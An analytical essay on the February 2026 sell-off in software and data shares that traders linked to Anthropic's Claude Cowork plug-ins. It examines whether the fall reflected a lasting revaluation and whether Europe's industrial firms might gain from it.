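# The February 2026 AI stock sell-off as an opportunity for Europe

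## The February 2026 sell-off and the Lidovky.cz column

In early February 2026 investors around the world sold shares in companies that make software, sell data or provide professional services. Traders tied the selling to new office tools from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Software shares had already been slipping for weeks. They fell more sharply on 3 and 4 February, and over the following days the selling spread to insurance brokers, wealth managers and property firms.

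A column in the Czech daily Lidovky.cz made the unusual argument that the sell-off reflected more than nervousness about AI and could open an opportunity for Europe. Searches found no copy of the column and no record of its author, title or exact date, so only this thesis is available.

The thesis looks odd at first because so many of the losers were European. RELX, a British company, owns the legal research service LexisNexis. Wolters Kluwer, from the Netherlands, also sells legal information and analytics, and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) runs an exchange and sells financial data. Each of the three lost more than a tenth of its market value on 3 February. SAP, the German business-software maker, was trading more than 41% below its 2025 high. Less than a year earlier it had been Europe's most valuable company, as Indyk and Masoni (2026) noted in a Reuters report that day. Anyone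 who expects Europe to gain has to show that other European companies, or Europeans who use AI, will gain more than these companies lost.

The thesis also combines two separate claims. Investors may have been right that AI threatens software companies, but Europe may still have gained nothing from it.

### The plug-ins of 30 January

Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, the tool at the centre of the episode, in January 2026. It is an AI agent, meaning that it carries out multi-step tasks as well as answering questions. It works in the folders on a user's computer and in the browser. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks* (2026) gave the example of a worker who has it summarise newly downloaded business documents. Programmers already had a similar agent, Claude Code, and Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*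 relays a description of Cowork as Claude Code for people who do not write software.

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic added plug-ins that tailor Cowork to a particular kind of work. It published 11 as open source so that companies could copy and change them, according to Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says New Cowork Plugins Tailor Claude to Specific Job Functions*, they cover sales, finance, law, marketing, customer support, data analysis, project management, biology research, general productivity, searching a company's documents, and making further plug-ins.

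A plug-in stores a company's way of doing a job. The sales plug-in, for instance, can connect Claude to a company's customer database, teach Claude the company's sales process, and give staff commands for researching a prospect or following up a call. Staff can adapt plug-ins using plain language rather than code.

The legal plug-in drew most of the attention. Anthropic's *Legal* describes a tool for in-house legal teams. The team first sets up a playbook, a settings file that lists the company's standard positions, the range of terms it will accept and the points that call for escalation. The plug-in then compares a contract with the playbook clause by clause, flags each clause in green, yellow or red, and suggests changes to the wording. It also sorts non-disclosure agreements into those that can go forward for standard approval, those that should go to a company lawyer and those that need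 a full review. For compliance work, it can check the status of agreements with suppliers and draft replies to routine requests, such as those from people who ask about their personal data. Anthropic tells users that licensed attorneys should review everything the tool produces.

Little of this was technically new. Damien Behan, innovation and technology director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman that the plug-in was in effect a set of prompts (written instructions to a language model) that anyone could download and use with a different model. Law firms already had similar prompts in other legal AI tools. Behan thought Cowork differed because it could read the files on a local computer and connect to a firm's other systems.

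The market reacted more to who had published the prompts than to the prompts themselves. AI companies such as Anthropic sell access to models, and other companies use those models to build products for particular users and tasks. The industry calls these products the application layer. XTB's *Software stocks in panic mode* (2026) attributed the violence of the market's reaction to Anthropic's move into that layer. Easton, Ren and Reinicke, in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services*, pointed out that a company with its own models could put pressure on both the old legal publishers and the newer legal AI start-ups. One of those start-ups, Legora, which Goodman calls Europe's fastest-growing legal AI company, builds on Claude, so its supplier, Anthropic, had become a possible competitor.

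Many of the companies that fell sell software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent by subscription, often at a price per user. The seller's revenue then depends on how many of the customer's staff need the program, so an AI agent that does office work can threaten this pricing model as well as the product. Michael Kennedy, who heads innovation at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, said, for example, that a contract tool priced at £10 per user, with only generic prompts behind it, had become harder to sell.

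### The falls of 3 to 6 February

American shares as a whole still rose on Monday 2 February. The heavy selling started on Tuesday, before the American market opened, with companies listed in London. Easton and colleagues report that traders attributed steep declines in RELX, LSEG and the credit-data company Experian to a release on Anthropic's website.

Published figures for that Tuesday differ, mainly because reporters took them at different times. Indyk and Masoni wrote during trading, so their figures show the falls before the market closed. The next day, Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) gave the full-day falls, measured from Monday's closing prices to Tuesday's, along with Wednesday morning's moves. Singh and Ahmed, also for Reuters, covered Thursday 5 February.

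| Company | 3 February, intraday | 3 February, closing | 4 February, intraday | 5 February, closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELX | down as much as 17% | down more than 14% | down about 3% | up 2.9% |
| Wolters Kluwer | down as much as 13% | down more than 12% | down about 3% | up 2% |
| Thomson Reuters | down more than 14% | down 16%, a record | flat in light trading | down 5.6% |
| LSEG | down between 4% and 10% | down nearly 13% | down as much as 6.9% | up 5.8% |
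| Source | Indyk and Masoni | Reuters | Reuters | Singh and Ahmed |

RELX and Wolters Kluwer recovered slightly before the close on Tuesday, while LSEG and Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the Westlaw legal database, kept falling. The intraday range for LSEG is wide because Indyk and Masoni gave a single range covering four London companies. RELX was on course for its largest daily drop since 1988.

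The European falls that day cannot all be attributed to the plug-ins. The French advertising group Publicis lost more than 9%, but it had just published its results. SAP was down 4.9% during trading, and had already lost about $40 billion in market value in one day the week before because of a disappointing cloud revenue forecast.

In the United States, the losses were fairly concentrated. A Goldman Sachs basket of American software shares fell 6% on Tuesday, its worst day since the tariff sell-off of April 2025, and an index of financial-services firms fell almost 7%. The Nasdaq 100, which covers large companies of many kinds, fell only 1.6%.

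Asian markets followed on Wednesday. The Japanese systems companies NEC, Nomura Research and Fujitsu dropped between 8% and 11%, and Xero, an accounting-software maker traded in Australia, fell as much as 16%. An index of Indian software exporters had its worst day in nearly six years. Asian technology shares overall held up better, because hardware makers dominate the sector there and chipmakers in particular had profited from AI spending.

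On Thursday 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, the industry's term for the most capable general models of a given time. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks it second among the 156 models that the research group tracked at its release. Goodman dates the launch to 6 February and links it to the growth of the losses towards $1 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, also suggested that the new model could make matters worse for software shares. American software shares fell 4.6% on 5 February, but Singh and Ahmed do not mention the new model in their account of that day's trading, and the release probably explains little of the drop.

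The European companies RELX, Wolters Kluwer and LSEG all rose on the same day that Microsoft fell 5% and the American business-software company ServiceNow fell 7.6%. LSEG gained the most of the three, but it recovered less than half of what it had lost on Tuesday alone.

Some of the money that left software went into other groups of shares, a move traders call a rotation. Investors moved from technology towards consumer staples, energy and industrial companies, which had lagged since late 2022. The rotation began before Anthropic released its plug-ins. Andrew Wells, chief investment officer at the Houston firm SanJac Alpha, told Singh and Ahmed that investors had been cutting their exposure to technology since the beginning of the year.

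A 2% rebound followed on Friday, according to GDN Online, which also reported that software and services shares had lagged the broad American market by nearly 24 percentage points over three months. The rebound did little for the companies hit hardest. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters' Canadian-listed shares ended the week down 20%, their steepest weekly fall on record, and that the financial research firm Morningstar had its worst week since 2009.

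### What the totals measure

Several totals for the losses circulated. They cover different companies over different days, though writers have often treated them as competing estimates of the same loss.

| Loss of market value | Shares counted | Days covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February only | Easton and colleagues |
| $611 billion | 164 stocks in those same sectors | The week of 2 to 6 February | Advisor Perspectives |

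The larger totals come from two other baskets. One is the S&P 500 software and services index, which covers the software companies among 500 large American firms. It lost about $830 billion over the six trading sessions from 28 January to 4 February, according to the market report *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*, though the report's headline gives the figure as $1 trillion. A 4.6% fall on Thursday brought the loss to about $1 trillion over seven sessions, the figure Singh and Ahmed use.

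The other basket is the software companies held by an exchange-traded fund, a fund whose shares trade on the stock market. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, put those companies' losses at almost $1 trillion over seven days. They published before the American market opened on Thursday, so their figure excludes that day's fall. The index's losses reached the same amount only with Thursday's fall included.

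Goodman attributes the $285 billion loss to Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and related legal-technology shares over five trading days, which conflicts with the other accounts. Easton and colleagues, who reported the number on 4 February, applied it to three whole sectors on one day, Tuesday, and their version is the better one to use. If their basket matches the 164 stocks in the weekly count, Tuesday accounted for a little under half of that week's loss.

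Software shares were already falling before Anthropic published the plug-ins. Both figures for the S&P index start on 28 January, two days before the publication. Reuters reported that American software and services shares fell nearly 13% over the five sessions that ended on 3 February, including nearly 4% on the last day. Roughly nine of the thirteen percentage points were therefore lost before that Tuesday, when traders began to blame the legal tool. The software fund had also lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. A headline saying that Claude set off a trillion-dollar sell-off therefore attributes to the plug-ins a good deal of selling that came before them. Reuters was more careful and called the launch one trigger among others.

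The trillion-dollar totals also measure very little of what happened in Europe. RELX, Wolters Kluwer, LSEG and SAP are all outside the S&P 500, so neither the $830 billion figure nor the $1 trillion figure that grew out of it includes their losses. The falls in individual European companies' shares are a better measure for the Lidovky.cz thesis.

Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and a company loses no cash when it falls. Earnings at the large American software makers had not collapsed either. Ford and Reinicke noted that ServiceNow and Salesforce had neither missed their earnings numbers nor told investors that they were losing customers because of AI. Instead, the valuation multiple had shrunk. This is the share price divided by a year's earnings or cash flow per share, and it depends heavily on what investors expect of later years. Toby Ogg, an analyst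 at JP Morgan, told Reuters that investors were now asking about years far beyond the usual three-year forecasts.

### The spread beyond software

The sell-off spread from software and data companies first to lenders and private-equity firms, because many of them had lent to software companies or bought them. Ares, KKR and TPG each fell by more than 10% at one point on 3 February. Blue Owl Capital Corp, a listed fund that lends to companies, dropped as much as 13% that day, its ninth fall in a row. Over four weeks, the prices of more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies also fell to levels at which traders regard the borrower as distressed.

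The selling then spread to businesses with no particular tie to software. On 12 February, Steve Sosnick of the brokerage Interactive Brokers wrote that it had hit software first, then insurance brokers, wealth managers and real estate brokers. In *An AI Minefield*, Sosnick (2026) gave Aon, Raymond James and CBRE as examples and saw their falls as signs of a market that runs on momentum and overreacts to bad news. These companies earn their money largely from giving advice and arranging deals, and investors feared that AI would damage that business too. All three are listed in the US, so Sosnick's sequence does not show how far the later waves reached European insurers or property firms.

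The name "AI sell-off" is slightly misleading, because investors mostly sold companies that they expected AI to hurt and kept investing in the companies that make it. On 12 February Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Legora was in talks to raise $400 million at a valuation of $5 billion to $6 billion, up from $1.8 billion in October 2025. Lawhive, a London law firm that organises its work around AI, raised $60 million two days after the rout. Some listed companies that had gained from the AI boom also fell. Alphabet, Google's parent, fell after it announced higher spending on AI than investors expected, and the British chip designer Arm fell after a weak revenue forecast.

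Relations between Anthropic and the legal publishers had changed by the end of the month. On 24 February Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect directly to business programs including DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce, and Thomson Reuters' chief executive, Steve Hasker, joined a customer panel at the event. The same day, LexisNexis said it was building into its own AI platform the legal plug-in that had set off the selling of shares in its parent, RELX. Goodman reports that Thomson Reuters shares then rose 11% and RELX shares 5.5%, though the legal-technology shares had still not recovered their early-February losses.

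## Whether the fall was more than nervousness

Analysts gave three main explanations for the February sell-off. Investors may have decided that software and data companies are permanently worth less, doubted that spending on AI data centres will earn a return, or followed one another in selling shares they already disliked. The first half of the Lidovky.cz thesis fails if herd selling explains the whole fall, but holds if investors also made a reasoned judgement about the future of software or about AI spending.

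### A lasting cut in what software is worth

The case for a lasting cut in software companies' valuations does not depend on Anthropic's legal plug-in being especially good. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the trading firm JonesTrading, made this argument on 4 February in an interview for BNN Bloomberg's *Market Outlook* (2026). He doubted that the tool was as disruptive as the market assumed, and thought no company was under direct threat yet. But investors had long paid high multiples for software companies' predictable subscription revenue, which are hard to justify if AI agents make that revenue less certain. O'Rourke said investors now needed a higher risk premium, the extra return they require for holding a risky asset. He also believed American shares had been in a bubble in 2025, and attributed part of the fall to its unwinding rather than to AI.

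In March, Goldman Sachs (2026) published *Will AI eat software?*, a set of interviews and analyses. In it, Gabriela Borges, who covers American software companies for the bank, said the fall was about terminal value, the part of a company's worth that comes from the years beyond analysts' detailed forecasts. In the 2022 downturn, investors had instead been reacting to near-term demand and rising interest rates.

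Investors had reasons to worry about growth before Anthropic's release. Borges counted 14 consecutive quarters in which software companies' revenue growth slowed and the cost of winning a new customer rose. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, used data in which growth instead reached its low in early 2025, recovered a little and then levelled off. In both accounts, growth was far below the 30% rates of the pandemic years.

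Rick Sherlund, an investment adviser whom Goldman Sachs interviewed, described how AI could slow growth further. More than 10,000 AI start-ups with venture funding were preparing to compete for a software-subscription market of about $400 billion. New competitors usually begin with small customers, who have invested less in their existing systems, and then move up to larger ones, as Salesforce and Workday did. Sherlund thought complicated workflows, customer data and large sales forces would give the established companies time but would not guarantee their survival.

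Borges was more optimistic. Many established products are "systems of record", the databases in which a business keeps its accounts, customer details or staff files. It makes more sense for an AI start-up to connect to such a database than to replace it, and the established companies can use the same AI models as the start-ups. She thought some of the selling had probably gone too far. The main danger she saw was that customers would spend their new money with the start-ups. The older companies would then lose market share and grow more slowly, but not collapse.

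Ben Snider, a strategist at the same bank, compared software with newspapers. Sozzi's *Goldman issues a blunt warning to beat-up software stock investors* (2026) quotes his finding that newspaper shares fell by an average of 95% between 2002 and 2009, and stopped falling only when earnings forecasts reached their low. Snider used the example to argue that shares in a threatened industry do not recover just because they look cheap. It does not show that software will decline in the same way, because he chose an industry that the internet did damage, and whether AI will damage software is still disputed. By April, Goldman Sachs' *Cybersecurity Firms Show Software Industry How to Navigate AI* (2026) called predictions of the end of the subscription model overdone, though it still expected disruptive competition.

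### How a small change in growth moves a share price

The standard formula for valuing a company shows why multiples could shrink in February while profits held up. In theory, a company is worth all the cash it will produce in future, with distant cash counting for less than cash that arrives soon. Investors make this adjustment with a discount rate, the yearly return they require. Suppose that a company will produce cash flow C over the coming year, that this amount then grows at rate g for ever, and that the discount rate is r. Its value is

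C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = C/(r − g)

The sum is finite only if r is larger than g. Dividing both sides by C gives the valuation multiple, 1/(r − g). The table shows how the multiple changes with different expectations.

| Case | Discount rate | Expected growth | Multiple | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9% | 5% for ever | 25 | none |
| Slower growth | 9% | 3% for ever | 16.7 | down 33% |
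| Higher risk premium | 11% | 5% for ever | 16.7 | down 33% |
| Slower growth after ten years | 9% | 5% for ten years, then 3% | 19.3 | down 23% |
| Slightly slower growth | 9% | 4.35% for ever | 21.5 | down 14% |

If investors cut their growth forecast from 5% to 3%, the company loses a third of its value, even though the coming year's cash flow stays the same. The effect is so large because most of the value lies far in the future. At 5% growth, the first three years supply only about 11% of it, and the years after the tenth supply 69%. Toby Ogg of JP Morgan told Reuters that investors were asking about the years beyond the usual three-year forecasts. Those years supply nearly nine-tenths of the value in this example.

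If RELX had been trading at 25 times its cash flow before its shares fell on 3 February, investors would have had to lower their forecast of its long-term growth by only about two-thirds of a percentage point to justify that day's loss.

The change for the whole industry was larger. Dynamic Business cites Goldman Sachs figures that put software shares at about 35 times the coming year's expected earnings in late 2025 and at 20 times after the sell-off. If earnings are treated as cash flow and the discount rate stays at 9%, the formula implies that expected annual growth fell from about 6.1% to 4%. This gives only a rough idea of how far expectations had to move, because the formula assumes that growth stays constant forever. A company that grew by 6.1% a year forever would eventually outgrow the economy, and investors expect some fast years followed by slower ones.

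The formula shows that a large fall can be rational, but not whether this one was, because it relies on a growth forecast that it can't test. It also doesn't show why a multiple fell, since raising the discount rate from 9% to 11% lowers the multiple by exactly as much as cutting growth from 5% to 3%. An investor may demand the higher return after careful thought, as O'Rourke recommended, or out of fright, and the price falls equally either way. The difference appears only later, because fright tends to wear off.

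### Doubt that AI spending will pay

Investors also worried about the companies paying for AI. Snyder (2026) reported in *What Price Is Right?* that Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft planned to spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Amazon alone forecast capital spending of $200 billion, when analysts had expected about $146 billion, and its shares fell more than 10%. Oracle had committed to roughly $250 billion of long-term data-centre leases, and its share price had halved.

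The sceptics' case rests on the scale of these plans. A 9% return on $650 billion would require profits of $58.5 billion a year, on top of the cost of replacing ageing chips. According to Evans (2026), Anthropic's revenue was then running at $14 billion a year, and OpenAI had taken in about $20 billion in 2025. The big four also earn money from AI by selling computing power to other customers and using AI in their own products, but most of the sales that investors were being asked to pay for did not exist yet.

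Amundi (2026), a French asset manager, interpreted the fall in American software shares as a demand for clearer evidence that AI investment would pay off, and not necessarily as a verdict on the software companies' business models. Robert Halver of the German Baader Bank told Deutsche Börse (2026) that investors had taken off their "rose-colored AI glasses" and were asking hard questions about profitability. But Petr Zajíc, Amundi's investment director in the Czech Republic, told the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny (2026) that there was no bubble, because the big technology companies' profits had grown about as fast as their share prices and they could afford the investment, unlike the newcomers of the dot-com boom. For him, the open question was how quickly they would earn the money back.

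This explanation fits Amazon and Oracle. It may also account for part of Microsoft's fall, since O'Rourke noted that Microsoft's cloud business had grown slightly less than expected given its spending. But it doesn't fit the European companies that lost the most on 3 February well, because RELX and Wolters Kluwer are not among the companies behind the $650 billion. If AI tools disappointed, legal publishers would have less to fear from them, and their shares should have risen.

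### Whether investors can fear both failure and success

Investors seemed to fear both that AI would fail and that it would succeed. Snyder called the two stories "seemingly incompatible", but Evans, an independent technology analyst, wrote that both could be true.

Share prices reflect probabilities, so they can reasonably fall both on the risk that AI will be useless and on the risk that it will replace software, even though nobody can sensibly be certain of both. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that AI disappoints and the owners of data centres lose half their value, and a one-in-three chance that it works so well that software companies lose half of theirs. Each group of shares is then worth a sixth less than it would be without its own risk, although the two outcomes never occur together. An investor who had ignored both risks and then noticed them would be right to pay less for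 both groups.

Both fears could come true at the same time. If many companies offer similar AI models, competition may push prices down towards cost. Lawyers and accountants would then have cheap, capable tools, software companies would have to lower their prices, and the owners of the data centres would still earn a poor return. The people and businesses that use AI would receive most of the benefit. An opportunity for Europe is easiest to imagine in this case, because Europe has many users and few of the companies making the largest investments.

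The timing of AI's progress also matters. Evans recalls the investor Marc Andreessen's remark that the failed ideas of the dot-com boom would work now, 20 years later. A chip bought in 2026 has to earn back its cost within a few years, whereas a software company's value depends on its profits over decades. If AI became reliable only in the mid-2030s, it would be too late to recover the cost of the chip but early enough to reduce the software company's value.

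### Herd selling

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson attributed the selling mostly to herd behaviour. In *Claude AI May Make Analyst Groupthink Even Worse*, Olson (2026) called financial markets fickle and conformist, noting that investors had gone within days from fearing an AI bubble to fearing AI disruption. Olson considered Anthropic's legal plug-in weaker than the tools of specialists such as Harvey and Legora. In Olson's account, many investors used the plug-in's release as an occasion to leave positions that already made them nervous.

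Other observers described the same mood. Emmanuel Cau, an analyst at Barclays, wrote that investors were showing "no mercy" to anything that looked like a loser from AI, and Quartz took the title of *Sell first, think later* (2026) from the bank's summary of their attitude. The Dutch asset manager Robeco also saw emotion at work. According to its *Software rethought* (2026), some shareholders just wanted to sell, although most software companies were still reporting earnings above analysts' estimates.

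Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, called the market's "doomsday scenario" for software "extremely overblown". He argued that many customers would not risk their data by moving to AI systems until doing so became safer. Paul Wick, chief investment officer at Seligman Investments, told Struta that there was no real sign of corporations dropping their large software suppliers for programs they had written themselves with AI.

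Ives and Wick mainly addressed fears about the next few years. Both could be right and the lower share prices still justified, because most of a software company's value comes from earnings further ahead. Wick himself saw a slower problem in staff cuts at large companies, which hurt suppliers that charge per user.

The timing of the losses also counts against panic as the only explanation. Richardson Wealth's *Mixed signals* (2026) reported on 10 February that the S&P 500 software index had fallen 31% since its record high in late October, with half of the drop coming in the previous two weeks or so. The other half had therefore come over about three months. Olson's account is consistent with this, since she says investors were already nervous, but she doesn't settle whether they had good reason to be. Slowing growth was one good reason. Another was that software companies paid their staff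 large amounts in shares, which reduces the portion of the company that existing shareholders own. Struta reports that this kind of pay had more than doubled since 2019.

Herd behaviour explains how fast and how far the selling spread better than it explains why the selling began. Evans remembers that in the dot-com crash, a story that made no sense could knock 10% or 15% off a share price, and a version of the same story could do it again six weeks later. The February selling spread beyond software in a similar way, too quickly for investors to have studied each business closely.

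### Company results since February

The autumn results of the five companies examined here do not show AI quickly replacing established software and legal databases. If that had begun, the results should show it.

RELX grew as fast as before. Its underlying revenue rose 7% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Koopman's *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* (2026), the same rate as a year earlier (RELX, *Trading Update*, 2025). Revenue in the legal division, which had seemed most exposed to Anthropic's plug-in, rose 10%, compared with 9% in the same months of 2025 (RTTNews, *RELX reaffirms FY outlook*, 2025). Growth rose from 5% to 6% in the scientific division and stayed at 8% in the risk division. RELX mentioned strong new sales in its April *Trading Update* (2026) and kept its full-year outlook in October. In a note listed in Morningstar's *RELX PLC ADR Analysis*,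 the analyst Rob Hales called the shares "deeply undervalued".

For the first nine months, Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported organic growth of 6%, a figure that excludes the effect of buying and selling businesses. It also kept its forecast for the year, according to dpa-AFX's *Wolters Kluwer 9-Month Revenue Improves; Backs Annual Guidance* (2026).

Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that organic revenue rose 10% in the third quarter, and 9% in the legal division. Recurring revenue, which comes mainly from subscriptions, rose 8%. According to trend.at's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026), the company raised its growth forecast for the year from about 8% to between 8.5% and 9%. The increase overstates the improvement, because the new forecast leaves out the printing business, in which Thomson Reuters has sold a majority stake, and the forecast for the three main divisions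 has not changed since August. AI developers also added to revenue by paying the Reuters news agency for articles to train their models on.

SAP had the fastest growth of the five in its main business. Its revenue rose 13% to €10.27 billion in the third quarter, and its cloud revenue rose 26%, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Crosses €10 Billion in Quarterly Revenue* (2026). SAP now expects full-year cloud revenue near the top of its forecast range. The cloud revenue expected from existing contracts over the next 12 months rose 28%. One-off items, mainly late revenue from customers who had been in financial trouble, helped raise cloud revenue, according to 鲍's *欧洲最大软件公司SAP三季度营收首破100亿欧元，云积压订单增长28%再新高* (2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. SAP also beat analysts' expectations for new cloud contracts, according to trend.at's *SAP wächst stark im Cloudbestand und wird optimistischer*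 (2026).

Salesforce's results were more mixed. Revenue for the quarter that ended on 31 October rose 13% to $11.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). But $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data-management company it had bought. Without Informatica, revenue would have grown between 8% and 9%. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by a third. Salesforce slightly raised the midpoint of its full-year forecast, but expected growth of only 8% to 10% in the next quarter. Its shares fell sharply on that forecast, according to Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026).

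These figures are only indirect evidence about renewals. Recurring revenue could hardly have risen 8% at Thomson Reuters if many subscribers had left. The figures are even weaker evidence about prices, because a company can report higher revenue while charging more to fewer users. RELX says customers will pay more for products built on its specialist data. Salesforce has begun to offer large customers one contract covering both its AI agents and its older products, which makes its revenue less dependent on the number of users. Its AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). The same article puts yearly revenue from its main AI and data products at about $3.9 billion, roughly 8% of the company's expected total.

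Ives and Wick have therefore been right so far about the near term. Any investor who sold RELX in February because they expected its legal business to shrink in 2026 made a mistake. The results provide almost no evidence about whether AI spending will be profitable, since none of these five companies is among the four that account for the $650 billion. They are also compatible with a lasting cut in value if investors were worried about later years. The fall was probably more than nervousness, because it began months before the plug-ins and followed a long slowdown in growth. Nervousness still seems the best explanation for why so much of it happened in a few days.

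### Why good results do not settle the dispute

In the table's fourth case, a company grows at 5% for ten years, as investors had expected, and then slows to 3%. It is worth 23% less today than a company that never slows. The two would publish identical results for a decade, so investors cannot tell from three good quarters at RELX or SAP whether its growth will eventually slow.

Subscriptions also delay the evidence. A customer who decided in February to replace a program may have to keep paying until the contract ends, and large organisations take time to move their data and retrain their staff. Koopman similarly says that demand at RELX is strong, but that the longer-term threat from AI rivals "has yet to be tested".

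Borges had said that for software shares to stabilise, "the numbers need to contradict the narrative", by which she meant that companies would have to beat their forecasts, raise them and win customers more cheaply. When her interviewer asked whether good numbers might only postpone the damage, she replied that a company also had to show that its results came from an advantage rivals could not easily copy, such as data that only it collects, and revenue growth alone does not show this.

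The same difficulty weakens the pessimists' case. If results in 2026 cannot disprove a forecast about the late 2030s, they cannot confirm it either, and an investor can keep believing it with very little evidence.

Long contracts offer one of the few early signs, because a customer who signs for several years expects the product to remain useful. Salesforce had $65.3 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of October, 10% more than a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's filing. The $33.6 billion due within 12 months had grown 14%, so the part due later had grown only about 6%. The timing of large renewals can distort this comparison, and one quarter is too short to establish a trend. But slower growth in the later part is what one would expect if customers were satisfied with their software today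 and less sure that they would want it in a few years.

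## The case that value moves to Europe's industry

Several commentators argue that Europe might gain from a lasting fall in the value of software companies. In their view, AI makes software cheap, so companies that depend on selling it lose value, while machines, energy equipment and materials stay scarce. Europe produces a great deal of these and has few large software companies to lose.

### Langr's three points

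Jakub Langr, co-founder of the company Rig, gave the clearest Czech statement of this argument in the business weekly Ekonom in October. In *Evropa prospala softwarový boom. Proč je to nyní její největší výhoda?*, Langr (2026) asks why having slept through the software boom is now Europe's greatest advantage. He begins with figures that people usually cite to show that Europe is behind. Listed software, internet platform and IT services companies are worth $15 trillion to $31 trillion in the United States, depending on how much of Apple, Amazon and Nvidia one counts as software. Similar companies in Europe, including Britain and Switzerland, are worth $1 trillion to $2 trillion.

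Trade follows the same pattern. Europe sells America machines, cars and medicines, and buys cloud computing, software, advertising and licences. In 2024 Europe had a surplus of about $231 billion in goods and a deficit of $173 billion in services.

Langr draws the opposite conclusion from the usual one, and gives three points in support:

- AI has made software cheaper, so the market is repricing the companies that live by selling it.
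- America is nevertheless pouring almost $1 trillion a year into the one input whose price is falling fastest.
- Value is moving to the physical world, where Europe is strong and where the United States is busy harming itself.

Langr seems to mean computing power for AI, given the size of the sum in the second point. Falling prices are a problem for anyone who has already bought it. If computing power became 30% cheaper every year, a competitor could build the same capacity three years later for about a third of the original cost.

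A fall in software shares would hurt the United States much more than Europe. A drop of one fifth would cost companies listed in the United States between $3 trillion and $6.2 trillion, and European ones between $200 billion and $400 billion. Europe would still bear some of the American loss, because its savers and pension funds own American shares.

Losing less than America is also not a gain for Europe. Morningstar's *Could European Stocks Be the Home of the Anti-AI Trade?* quotes Josh Brown, chief executive of Ritholtz Wealth Management, as saying "it's not what Europe has, it's what Europe doesn't have". That is a good reason for an investor to hold European shares instead of American ones, but Europe becomes richer only if its own products rise in value or it pays less for what it buys.

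### From cheap software to scarce machines

Factories use software and machines together. When software becomes cheaper, automating a production line costs less, more companies do it, and demand for the machines rises. Software makers can meet extra demand almost at once by copying a program, whereas a turbine or a chip-making machine takes months or years to build. Machine makers can therefore raise prices or fill their order books.

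A fall in the price of software is not enough to support this argument, because revenue also depends on the quantity sold. If the price halves, customers spend 50% more in total if they use three times as much software, but 25% less if they use one and a half times as much. Established sellers lose in the second case, and they can also lose in the first if new competitors take the additional business.

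Several European sellers have not lost out so far. In August, Marchandon reported in *Europe's established tech firms emerge as unexpected AI winners* that SAP, the consultancies Capgemini and Sopra Steria, and the cloud company OVHcloud had seen stronger demand, faster growth or better forecasts. Capgemini's bookings rose 9.2%. Their customers had found it harder to make AI work with old programs and scattered data than to get access to a model. These results show that Europe has more of this business to lose than the argument implies, and Marchandon notes that automation could still reduce margins on simpler consulting and software work.

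There is better evidence that investors now value physical assets more highly. Brown coined the name HALO, for "heavy assets, low obsolescence", in February. *The HALO effect* (Jaisson, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2026), a Goldman Sachs report published on 24 February, applied the name to companies whose physical assets are hard to replicate and stay useful as technology changes, such as electricity grids, pipelines and critical machinery. The bank's basket of asset-heavy European companies had outperformed its asset-light basket by 35% since the start of 2025. Siddhi Purohit, a portfolio manager at RBC BlueBay, told Morningstar that businesses built on real assets make up about 38% of the European market and 18% of the American one.

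The 35% is weak evidence for Langr's argument, though. Jaisson and colleagues also attribute it to higher interest rates, public spending and efforts to bring supply chains closer to home. They found that the two groups' valuations converged mainly because investors paid more for asset-heavy companies. Software was one of the few asset-light areas where they paid less.

The baskets do not separate machinery from software very well either. Industrial goods and services make up 22% of the heavy basket but 29% of the light one, since the category includes staffing agencies and other business services. Utilities and energy companies make up 28% of the heavy basket and about 1% of the light one. The comparison therefore reflects the performance of power companies and oil producers at least as much as that of machine makers.

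### A manufacturer's software bill

Industry could also gain by paying less for software. In a hypothetical example, a European manufacturer spends €10 million a year on software licences and nothing on AI. It then replaces some programs with AI tools, which cost €1 million a year, and negotiates lower prices for the rest. Its licence bill falls to €7 million, so it saves €2 million a year overall.

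The manufacturer saves €2 million a year. Its software suppliers lose €3 million in revenue, and the AI company gains €1 million. If the manufacturer spends €4 million on moving its data and retraining staff, it needs two years to earn that back.

Whether Europe as a whole gains depends on who sold the original software. The table assumes that the AI company is American.

| Origin of the lost licences | Manufacturer | European software companies | Europe overall |
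|---|---|---|---|
| All American | + €2 million | none | + €2 million |
| Half American, half European | + €2 million | – €1.5 million | + €0.5 million |
| All European | + €2 million | – €3 million | – €1 million |

If s is the European share of the lost licence revenue, Europe's net gain in millions of euros is 2 − 3s. The gain turns negative when European software companies bear more than two thirds of the loss. The services deficit Langr cites suggests that much of the software Europe uses is American, so the typical company is probably nearer the top of the table. A manufacturer that cancels SAP licences to pay an American AI company is in the bottom row.

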